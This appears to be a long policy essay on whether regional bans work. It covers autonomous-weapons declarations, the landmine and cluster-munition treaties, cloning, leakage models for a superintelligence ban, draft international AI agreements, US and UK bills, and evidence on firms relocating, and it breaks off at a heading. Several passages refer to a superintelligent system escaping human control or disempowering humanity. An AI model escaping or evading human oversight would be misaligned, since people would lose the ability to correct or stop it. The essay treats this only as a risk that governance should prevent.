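Three groups of states had already taken a common position. In February 2023, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), many of whose members had taken part in Belén, issued its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. Members of the West African bloc ECOWAS adopted the Freetown Communiqué in Sierra Leone in April 2024.

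All three texts call for a binding international treaty that includes both prohibitions and regulations, and for meaningful human control over the use of force. None prohibits autonomous weapons in its own region. A Caribbean or West African government that bought such a weapon would embarrass its neighbours but would not violate its region's text.

The declarations are political commitments, which parliaments did not have to ratify. They could still matter in law as evidence of what these governments believe, but they are weak evidence of a customary ban, because a government that asks for a new prohibition is usually admitting that existing law does not contain one.

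### Could these groups write their own treaty?

The CCW does not prevent willing states from agreeing to a stricter ban. Its Article 2 provides that the convention does not detract from other obligations under humanitarian law, and no protocol gives anyone a right to use autonomous weapons. If the experts produce a weak protocol in 2028, states that already have a stricter treaty could join the protocol too.

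They could also try to get round the veto without leaving the CCW. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol and invite all states. With 128 parties, that takes 65, and 66 had already said they were ready to negotiate, though some of them might not vote to call a conference over objections. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the original convention. They adopted it by consensus, so Russia could argue that it could still veto the protocol's adoption.

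The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a few states cannot block a treaty there. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The 163 votes of October 2026 suggest that a similar majority might exist for a treaty on autonomous weapons, although some of those governments would hesitate to start talks without the largest military powers.

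A regional treaty would need the fewest governments. Latin American states already have a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and West African states signed a binding convention on small arms in 2006, seven years before the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty. Either region could prohibit its members from making, buying or using autonomous weapons and from letting allies station or test them there. The ban would be most useful between members, since no army in the region would need such weapons merely because a neighbour had them.

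A ban among willing states would do much less about weapons from outside. The United States, Russia, China and Israel could keep developing them and would lose only a small part of their export market. Members would need separate promises from these producers that the weapons would not be used against them. Members of nuclear-weapon-free zones have often struggled to obtain similar promises about nuclear weapons.

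Geography would also weaken a West African treaty. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, whose armies use armed drones against insurgents, left ECOWAS in January 2025, so the ban would not cover a large area in the middle of the region unless they joined separately. Compliance would be difficult to check everywhere. Inspectors can count landmines in a depot, but after they leave, a drone's owner can change the software that determines whether it waits for a person's approval.

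In a 2024 statement to the UN, Japan's government justified continuing to wait by arguing that effective rules required the participation of every country concerned, including those with the most advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 considered this reasonable, because a treaty without China, North Korea and Russia would bind Japan but not its neighbours. This objection is serious for a country in Japan's position, but weaker in the Caribbean, where no government faces a hostile neighbour with a large arsenal of autonomous weapons.

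China's position might still change. In 2023 it said it would support a binding ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons once states agreed on definitions and conditions were ripe, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. This leaves China free to decide when conditions are ripe, and its definition might cover few of the weapons that armies want.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

States have gone outside the CCW to write a stricter treaty twice before. In May 1996, the convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban on antipersonnel mines (those set off by a person's presence or touch) to sign one by the end of 1997. These governments negotiated in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and refused the exceptions the United States requested, including one for Korea.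 In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some explode only when a civilian touches them years later. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* reproduces a request that six states made to the CCW's parties in October 2006. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were among those six and also among the seven in 2026. The CCW conference did not agree to the request, and Norway invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban that entered into force in August 2010.

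The landmine treaty now has about 160 parties and the cluster munition treaty about 110. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas have joined neither.

The producers later tried to bring cluster munitions back to the CCW. In 2011 the United States and others supported a protocol that would have banned only older models. Austria, Mexico and Norway's *Draft Alternative Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011) left cluster munitions undefined so that it could not contradict the stricter treaty. Some fifty states opposed the producers' version, fearing it would make the newer weapons look acceptable, and the talks collapsed. The consensus rule that had led these states to negotiate their treaty outside the CCW now let them protect it by blocking a weaker one. Supporters of a strict treaty on autonomous weapons could block a weak protocol in the same way.

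#### What changed among members

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Members of the cluster munition treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million small bombs. Nobody has reported any use by a member since 2008. These are the clearest effects of the two treaties, because most of the weapons would probably still be in depots otherwise.

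Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, recorded about 25 people killed or injured each day by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999. By 2013 the figure had fallen to about nine. The treaty helped by attracting money for clearance, but wars in heavily mined countries such as Angola had also ended. The figure had risen again to about 17 a day in 2024, after wars in Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar. Home-made mines had also spread, laid by armed groups that a treaty between states cannot bind.

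#### What changed outside

Legal exports of antipersonnel mines almost stopped, even from countries that had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States has hardly used such mines since the Gulf War of 1991. Supporters of the treaty attribute this to stigma, because it is embarrassing to use or sell a weapon that most governments have outlawed. The American case fits that explanation but does not prove it, since mines were not very useful in most of the wars the country fought after 1991.

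Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, ended production in 2016. The company cited weak orders and said the political environment had made it hard to get official approval for foreign sales. Neither the United States nor the main foreign buyers had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

Stigma restrained states much less once a major war began. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022. The United States began sending Ukraine its own in July 2023, and approved sending antipersonnel mines in November 2024. President Biden called the decision to send cluster munitions difficult, which suggests that the ban still had some influence, but he judged that Ukraine's shortage of ammunition mattered more.

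### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Governments then agreed almost unanimously that nobody should produce a cloned baby, and the Council of Europe had a protocol ready for signature by January 1998. The protocol prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and allows no exceptions. It entered into force in March 2001 and binds about two dozen states. Germany and the United Kingdom have not joined.

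The negotiators finished quickly partly because they let each country define "human being" for itself, which left open the hard question of whether scientists may clone embryos for research and never implant them.

A proposed UN treaty against cloning babies failed because states disagreed about whether to ban research cloning too. France and Germany proposed the global ban in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and many others insisted that it also cover research cloning, while Belgium, the United Kingdom and several others refused. In November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. The Assembly settled for a declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", which each government can interpret in its own way. The United Kingdom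 voted against it and continued to license research cloning.

The declaration covers more countries and, at least on one reading, more kinds of cloning than the protocol, but only the protocol creates legal duties. States that wanted the wider prohibition helped prevent a binding global treaty on the part nearly everyone accepted. The five hypothetical states could make the same mistake if they refused to support a global limit of 10²⁷ operations because they wanted 10²⁶. They would do better to accept the global limit and put their stricter one in a regional agreement.

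Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. The protocol probably contributed little to this, because dozens of countries outside it passed their own bans and the procedure would be dangerous for both mother and child. Countries also faced no strategic pressure to start cloning, since a country outside the protocol that allowed cloned babies would not have made its neighbours less safe.

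### When an outsider becomes a threat

Armies use landmines to slow an invasion. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They argued that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later, citing the long-term threat from Russia, which had laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

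The Baltic states' withdrawals from the mine ban treaty took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty, in March 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined it. The departing governments promised to keep observing humanitarian law, including its rules on protecting civilians from mines.

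Five departures are few for a treaty with 166 parties, but the countries that left were among those for which giving up mines was the greatest military sacrifice. A country that expects no invasion gives up little by banning them. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty and criticised Finland's decision, so fear of a neighbour doesn't by itself determine whether a country leaves. Norway had helped to create the treaty, while Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, after years of hesitation.

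An autonomous weapons ban would probably face the same pressure, because a drone that keeps working after an enemy jams its radio link is most valuable against an enemy that has similar drones. Latin American and West African members would have less reason to leave than countries on Russia's border, many of which might not join at all. Stigma would work best before armies come to rely on the weapons. Activists cited by ABC News say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in some conflicts, but that this use is not yet widespread.

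A hostile country nearby could threaten the five states' training limit by training a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in their power grids. If one of the five decided that only a larger model of its own could protect it, it would want to leave, and its departure might make the other four feel less safe.

The five could make leaving harder, but the landmine treaty shows that this can give governments a reason to leave early. Withdrawal requires six months' notice, and a state at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine was already fighting, so it could not leave in time for withdrawal to help. In July 2025 it declared the treaty suspended instead, which the text does not provide for, and several other parties objected. A government that fears an invasion therefore has good reason to withdraw while it is still at peace, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic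 states did.

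## The argument that relocation defeats a regional ban, tested on superintelligence

A company may be able to avoid a regional AI ban just by working somewhere else, while a government that regrets joining one usually has to give notice and wait. Opponents of strict rules therefore argue that such a ban drives dangerous work to places with weaker rules and leaves the world no safer. The argument is weak for some uses of AI, such as live face recognition by the police. It is much stronger for superintelligence, because a disaster caused by such a system would probably not stop at a border.

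### Four premises

The argument has four premises, each open to a serious objection: a developer loses more by obeying the ban than by moving, the developer can move the banned work, some other place will accept it, and the work does as much harm from there.

#### The ban costs more than moving

The company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations cannot do that run if it stays in the five states, so it loses the difference between the model it wanted and the best model it may lawfully train there. If a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would earn almost as much, the company has little reason to move its engineers and build a new data centre. Moving also won't recover customers in the region if the five states ban sales as well.

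This objection is much weaker for superintelligence. A company that expects to build the most valuable product in history, or fears that a rival will build it first, won't see a smaller model as a close substitute.

#### The work can move

Software is easy to move across borders, and a developer can rent computing abroad, but skilled people are harder to replace. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They add that the group critical to frontier development is commonly thought to number only in the hundreds. If most of that group refused to emigrate, the company could be unable to continue the project even after moving its servers.

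However, a few hundred well-paid people is a small number to relocate, and some could stay home and operate a foreign data centre remotely. A regional ban that covers only computers inside the region would not stop those who stay.

#### Another place will accept it

A developer leaving the five needs only one willing host, and many governments would welcome the investment. A host takes on the danger along with the jobs, so a government that understood the danger of superintelligence would have the same reason to refuse as the five have. But the willing host may not believe the warnings. After President Trump's speech to the UN in September 2026, a developer could reasonably expect a welcome in the United States.

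#### The harm is the same from there

Some harms are confined to the places where people use the system. Relocation can also change how dangerous the developer's work is. A developer that moves may have fewer chips and weaker staff, which would slow it down, or it may face no inspectors, which would make an accident more likely. The premise that the danger is the same wherever the developer works can therefore be wrong in either direction.

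### How much leakage cancels a ban?

These objections rarely defeat a premise completely, so it is more useful to estimate how much work moves and how dangerous that work becomes. A small model, with purely illustrative numbers, helps to estimate both.

Suppose a ban stops B units of risky work inside a region. A share L of that work, the leakage rate, reappears outside because of the ban, and each unit there is k times as risky as at home. The ban removes B units of risk and adds kLB, so the net reduction is B(1 − kL).

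With B = 100 and L = 0.3, 30 units of work move. If they are as risky as before (k = 1), the ban reduces total risk by 70 units. If they are four times as risky (k = 4), they add 120 units of risk, and the total rises by 20. The ban breaks even when kL = 1, or at k of about 3.3 when L = 0.3.

Even if all the work moves, the ban leaves total risk unchanged when k = 1, meaning the work is as risky in its new location as in the old one. The ban makes the world more dangerous only if it pushes work somewhere riskier. But a low leakage rate doesn't guarantee success, because the developers who leave may be the ones who most dislike supervision. If only a tenth of the work moved but became twelve times as risky, total risk would again rise by 20.

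#### Who bears the harm

The region's own gain can differ from the world's. If g is the share of the outside harm that reaches the region, and all of B is harm that the region itself would have suffered, the region gains B(1 − gkL). The table keeps B = 100 and L = 0.3.

| Share of outside harm that reaches the region | Region's gain if k = 1 | Region's gain if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.05 (close to police face recognition) | 98.5 | 94 |
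| g = 0.5 | 85 | 40 |
| g = 1 (close to superintelligence) | 70 | −20 |

When a city bans its police from using live face recognition, cameras in another country don't scan people on its streets, so g is near zero except for residents who travel. Leakage is probably low too, since a police force can't move abroad to escape the law. A company might sell more of the software elsewhere, but the ban would still protect the people it was meant to protect.

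When g is small, the region's own gain can hide a moral problem. With k = 4, the region in the first row gains 94 units of safety while the world becomes 20 units less safe, because people elsewhere bear almost all of the 120 units of added harm. Countries that shipped hazardous waste abroad did something similar. A region that cares only about itself could count such a ban as a success, so the parties to a global treaty also have to consider B(1 − kL), the net change in the world's safety.

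### Why superintelligence is the hard test

If a superintelligent system escaped human control, it would endanger the five states wherever its developer had trained it. With g near 1, they can't protect themselves by sending the work elsewhere, and they gain no more from the ban than the world does.

Even if no developer moves, others outside the region may build superintelligence. Opponents of a ban often confuse this problem with relocation. The leakage rate counts only work that reappears elsewhere because of the ban. Work that foreign laboratories would have done anyway is not leakage, but it still limits what the ban can achieve.

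Suppose every project to build superintelligence has an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. With one project in the region and one outside, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. A regional ban cuts it to 10% if the project inside stops and doesn't move abroad. With one project inside and ten outside, the same ban cuts the chance only from about 69% to 65%. These figures are illustrative, and real projects would not be independent, because they copy one another's methods. Even so, a region with few of the world's developers can enforce its ban perfectly and remain almost as exposed as before.

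### A draft treaty to stop it everywhere

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

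Both estimates measure the time rivals need to reach today's best models. As the paper acknowledges, nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take. The six-month figure could be too low if Chinese companies advance partly by copying American ones, because a pause would leave them nothing new to copy. It could be too high if American researchers responded to the pause by moving abroad and taking their knowledge with them.

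#### Limits on training and research

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations. This limit is a hundredth of the five states' limit and a thousandth of the invented global treaty's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have prohibited it. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing before it starts. Smaller runs need no approval. Developers may not use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

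To enforce these limits, governments would have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could do little.

The draft also restricts research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that trend continued for five years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 243, and a model that takes almost 100,000 chips for three months today would take about 400 chips for the same time. A regional limit that covered only large training runs would become easier to escape every year, because a developer would have fewer chips to move and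 hide.

The research rules bar members from hosting, funding, supervising or teaching prohibited research, and from supplying chips for it. A company therefore couldn't relocate its office, engineer and data centre to three different member countries and then claim that no country was responsible.

The 2025 draft may already be too narrow in another respect, because it mostly leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would also need to control how models are run once those models could substantially automate AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI have arguably begun, because AI engineers now rely so heavily on coding agents. If they are right, a developer could move copies of an existing model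 abroad and continue the research there without first doing a large training run.

#### Washington and Beijing in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could admit others later. All its proactive decisions would need consensus, and either country could veto proposals from the technical body that runs inspections and adjusts the limits.

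The council could also amend the agreement for all members. Other members could suggest changes and attend a conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. This departs from the usual rule on amendments and allows quick changes, but countries outside the council would have to trust two rivals to make good ones.

#### Countries that refuse to join

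The draft makes membership attractive by denying outsiders the means to compete. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make chips. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, though the commentary suggests that members could end this access too.

If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. They could use the same measures against a member that broke the rules or a state that had left. A state must give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

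The use of force is legally the weakest part of the draft. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where an armed attack occurs, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers even an attack that is about to begin. A training run is still further from an armed attack. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another for such strikes, but they can't sign away the protection that the Charter gives a country outside the agreement.

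A practical reply is that a government that believed it faced extinction would act whatever the lawyers thought, so it is better to agree on conditions beforehand. That is plausible, but it means the draft stops developers from moving to non-member countries only if its members are ready to carry out the threat. Five small states on their own could not make the threat credible against a large country.

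#### Could some members be stricter?

The draft does not forbid some members from setting stricter limits, though no article expressly allows it. Article IV requires each party to prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a minimum restriction. Five members that preferred a limit of 10²³ could therefore adopt it among themselves under the general law of treaties.

Article IV also says parties and companies "may conduct" runs below 10²² operations "without oversight or approval from the CTB", the agreement's technical body. A developer might cite this against a regional ban, but the natural reading is that the company needs no permission from the CTB, not that its own government must let it proceed. Similarly, chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to sell.

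The draft's exceptions only loosen its limits. The technical body may permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, but no member has to host them.

The five would still have reason to ask for a savings clause, because the council could turn the floor into a ceiling without their consent. The council could delete an ordinary savings clause in the same way, so the clause would have to state that the council may not amend it unless every affected party agrees.

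With such an agreement in force, relocation would matter much less, because a company that moved could escape the stricter regional rule but not the global limit on the most dangerous runs. If it left the five to train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations, it would face American and Chinese inspectors in any other member country.

### When some countries stay outside

Some states may not join a global agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and all NATO members sign one that limits training compute, while some states with much weaker AI industries stay out. He also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips. The great powers would then keep their promises mainly to protect their reputations.

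Under those conditions, signatories will want a way out if an outsider catches up. Finke imagines that a country that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The signatories need to be free to exceed the limit before the newcomer can overtake them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal.

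If a signatory gave notice of withdrawal on the day construction began, it would be released from the treaty at about the time the new data centre opened. But a government that noticed the building site two months late would still be bound for two months after the site was finished. Construction times may also change, and the largest sites, which use a gigawatt of power, are planned to take at least 12 months to build. A four-month notice period is fairly short by historical standards. Of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, about 72% had longer ones.

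Finke's notice period is four months and the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues is 12 because they make different assumptions about outsiders. In the Scher draft, members would cut off an outsider's chips and, if necessary, attack its data centres, so a member would have less need to leave quickly. Finke's signatories might have no reliable way to predict or prevent the outsider's progress. But the shorter period also gives the remaining members only four months to respond when one of their own decides to race ahead. If no capable outsider existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

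A state might try to rely on general treaty law instead of a withdrawal clause. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances under strict conditions, and Finke suggests that the rise of a capable outsider might meet them. But Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators would almost certainly have discussed this one.

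Relocation makes the problem worse for the five states, because their own ban might help to create the outsider. A neighbour with cheap electricity and no AI industry could gain one from the companies that the ban drove out. Construction times suggest that this could happen within a year, or sooner if the neighbour already had a suitable data centre.

Finke proposes an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. Parties that couldn't agree on the conditions could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A fixed term might reduce relocation, since a company may prefer waiting five years to moving permanently. But as Finke points out, developers who expect the limit to end can use the time to prepare for a rapid restart.

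### The bills in Washington and London

Some lawmakers want national bans on superintelligence before any treaty exists. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the American and British bills to growing fears that AI systems could escape human control. Neither is a regional ban, but both face the objection that others will keep developing superintelligence.

#### The United States

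*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September 2026, defines superintelligence more broadly than most researchers do. The ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system only as capable as people could therefore fall under it. The ban also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

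The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules for reviewing models. A company that broke or tried to circumvent the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. These penalties affect the first premise of the relocation argument because they make it much riskier to stay and cheat, but they may also make it more attractive to leave, unless the law also applies to Americans who do the same work abroad.

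In response to the objection about other countries, the sponsors' bill would have the United States seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". This response is stronger coming from the United States than it would be from most countries, because the United States is home to many of the leading developers and has influence over the supply of advanced chips. But the plan still depends on persuading other countries, and domestic companies would have to stop before anyone knew whether it had worked.

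Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies support it nevertheless. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, said that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Such employees matter to the second premise because a company can't easily move a project if its engineers think nobody should do it.

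#### The United Kingdom

The British bill comes from Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. More than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

Ben Lake, a Welsh MP from Plaid Cymru, advocated restrictions in a Commons debate on 26 October. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that he wanted Britain to restrict the development of superintelligent AI and also pursue an international agreement to control it. Like the American sponsors, Lake treats a national rule as part of a wider effort. This is the only convincing answer to the relocation argument when g is near 1.

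Relocation is a more serious problem for Britain than for the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company with large offices in California. If Britain banned its most advanced research, the company could move the project to the United States without needing a new owner, employer or computing supplier. Leakage could then be close to 100%, unless many researchers refused to move or American law changed too.

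### The case for acting first

Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A ban might delay superintelligence, influence other governments or improve the terms of a later treaty even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence permanently, so the relocation argument doesn't refute Miotti's case.

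#### Delay

A six-month delay would be valuable if governments used it to test inspection methods, improve security and negotiate, but worth very little if they spent it waiting for competitors to catch up. The delay also depends on which countries pause. If the leading country stops, its rivals need time to reach the same point, whereas a pause by five countries without a leading developer would not slow the frontier.

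Even the leader's pause could turn out badly. If rivals caught up and everyone then resumed at once, several evenly matched companies would be racing, each with less room to slow down. A country that acts first therefore needs a plan for the end of the pause.

#### Example

A country's restraint can influence a rival that is racing mainly out of fear. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should work to improve safety, both alone and with others. They think a race could end with a rival in the lead, a war between the superpowers or the loss of human control over AI. People justify an American sprint by citing a Chinese effort that the sprint itself might provoke.

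The effect of a halt depends on why the rival is developing AI. If Beijing fears that Washington will use superintelligence to dominate it, a verified American halt would remove much of the reason to hurry. If Chinese companies mainly want profit, or their government wants dominance for itself, they would see the halt as an opportunity. The word "yet" matters too, because evidence about China's intentions in 2026 may soon be out of date. An example from the five states would do less to calm such fears, because neither superpower is afraid that those states will build superintelligence first.

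#### Bargaining power

A country that has stopped its own companies can ask others to stop without looking hypocritical. An American ban would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss a proposed treaty as a way to preserve the American lead. It would also give American companies a reason to lobby for the treaty, since they would want their foreign competitors to face the same ban.

But Washington might get a Chinese halt in return for its own, and stopping unconditionally first would weaken its position because it could no longer offer that trade. Scher and colleagues sketch a more gradual path, in which the two countries first declare common aims and share information, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later accept limits that inspectors can verify. Neither side would have to make the largest sacrifice before it had some evidence about the other.

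For a similar purpose, the five states could adopt their ban for three years and renew it only if a set number of other countries had joined. This condition would give them something to offer if other countries valued their restraint. But it would also encourage developers to keep their teams and sites ready for the expiry date, so the five would have to decide whether the extra leverage was worth making the halt less certain.

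## Evidence on whether firms move to escape strict rules

Nobody has measured how much AI development a regional ban drives elsewhere, because no group of states has yet banned training large models. The nearest evidence comes from laws on air pollution, carbon emissions, personal data and fertility treatment. In most of these fields some activity moved, but often less than forecasters expected. Computing for AI seems to move more easily. When the United States stopped selling its best AI chips to China, Chinese companies rented the same chips in other countries.

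### Factories and clean-air laws

A pollution haven is a place that attracts dirty industries because its environmental rules are weak. Economists at first found little evidence of pollution havens, partly because they compared different countries or industries at a single moment. A country with a lot of heavy industry may adopt strict rules because of its pollution, so strict rules and dirty factories appear together even if the rules are driving some factories away.

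Later studies followed the same industries or companies over time. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, though, the effect of these costs equalled only about 10% of the growth in trade.

Rema Hanna used data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. Under the Clean Air Act, factories face tougher rules in counties that fail federal air standards, so Hanna could compare companies by where their plants were. The tougher rules led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%. The extra investment did not go disproportionately to developing countries, so companies evidently wanted more from a new site than weak rules.

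Even a partial move can do serious harm. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air to a tenth of the old level. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that airborne lead fell sharply near the affected American plants, most of which recycled car batteries, while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Babies born within two miles of Mexican recycling plants were then less healthy at birth than those born slightly farther away. In the leakage model, this is the case where work moves to a place with weaker rules and k may be well above 1.

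### Carbon prices: forecasts and records

*Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III of the EU ETS and beyond* defines the carbon leakage rate as the rise in emissions in unregulated regions divided by the fall in the regulated one. Most forecasts come from models that represent the world economy as a set of equations. The modeller raises the carbon price in one region and calculates how production, trade and fuel use change everywhere. In 2014, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 310 such estimates from 25 studies. Without a charge on imports, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%.

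Studies of what companies actually did have mostly found less movement. They mainly examine the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which since 2005 has required power stations and large factories to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used reports from 1,122 companies on their emissions in each world region from 2007 to 2014. It focused on multinationals because a company that already has plants abroad can shift production most easily. The study found no evidence that the 261 companies subject to the EU ETS moved emissions out of Europe, even in energy-intensive industries.

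A 2020 review of the statistical research, *The Impact of the EU Emissions Trading System on Competitiveness*, also found no evidence of significant leakage. But most of the data predated 2013, and few researchers had studied whether companies were building their next plants elsewhere. A systematic review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, later reported that the EU ETS and China's pilot schemes caused some investment to relocate, but that the evidence on goods trade and on shifts within companies is mixed.

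#### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The models and the company studies partly measure different things. If Europe burns less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more. Models count this increase as leakage even though no company has moved, and a study of European companies would not detect it. In a loosely similar way, an AI ban that reduced demand for chips in one region could make them cheaper elsewhere.

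The carbon price was also low for most of the years studied, frequently below €10 a tonne, whereas modellers often assume a much higher one. And the EU protected the industries most likely to move. *Carbon Leakage* (2013), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that these industries received free allowances after studies had predicted significant leakage. A company usually had to keep its plant running to go on receiving them, so the EU was in effect paying it to stay. The low leakage that researchers later observed is therefore partly a result of the free allowances.

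Relocation can also be slow, since a steelmaker won't abandon a working furnace over a modest charge but may build the next one in another country. Nicolas Koch and Houdou Basse Mama found that the EU ETS led only a small group of German multinationals to invest more outside Europe. These firms were not among the heaviest emitters and were mostly in lighter industries such as machinery, whose plants are easier to move. This is a warning for AI, because ease of moving may predict relocation better than the cost of the rule does.

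### What Europe's data protection law did to technology companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, and it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in the EU and the United States in the months before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount per deal by 39.6%. These are short-run effects, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how strictly authorities would apply the law.

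Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Mert Demirer and colleagues used data from a large cloud computing provider and found that, two years after the law took effect, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American ones.

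None of these results shows that a company moved. Suppose investors would have financed 100 European start-ups without the law and financed 82 with it. The founders of the other 18 might have gone to California, taken jobs at a large company in Munich or given up, and the number of European deals would be the same in each case. In the comparison with the United States, any money that moved from Berlin to Boston lowers the European figure and raises the American one, so the gap between them overstates the total loss. Most of the missing apps probably did not reappear anywhere, since removing an app from a worldwide store withdraws it from every country.

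The GDPR also gave companies little reason to move, because a social network that left Dublin for Texas would still have to obey the law when it served Germans. In 2018 Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had a contract with the American parent company instead of its Irish subsidiary, which put them outside the GDPR. The change did not require moving any engineers or servers. European users kept their contract with the Irish company, and Facebook said it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere.

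Some American publishers gave up the European market when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Two months later, more than 1,000 American news sites were still blocking visitors from the EU, though most had few European readers to lose.

### AI companies: the seat, the staff and the sales

"Leaving Europe" can mean moving a company's legal seat, staff, computing or sales. A company can move any of these without the others, and each move escapes a different kind of rule. For example, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would still be subject to the five states' training limit if it kept its data centre in one of those states.

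#### Headquarters

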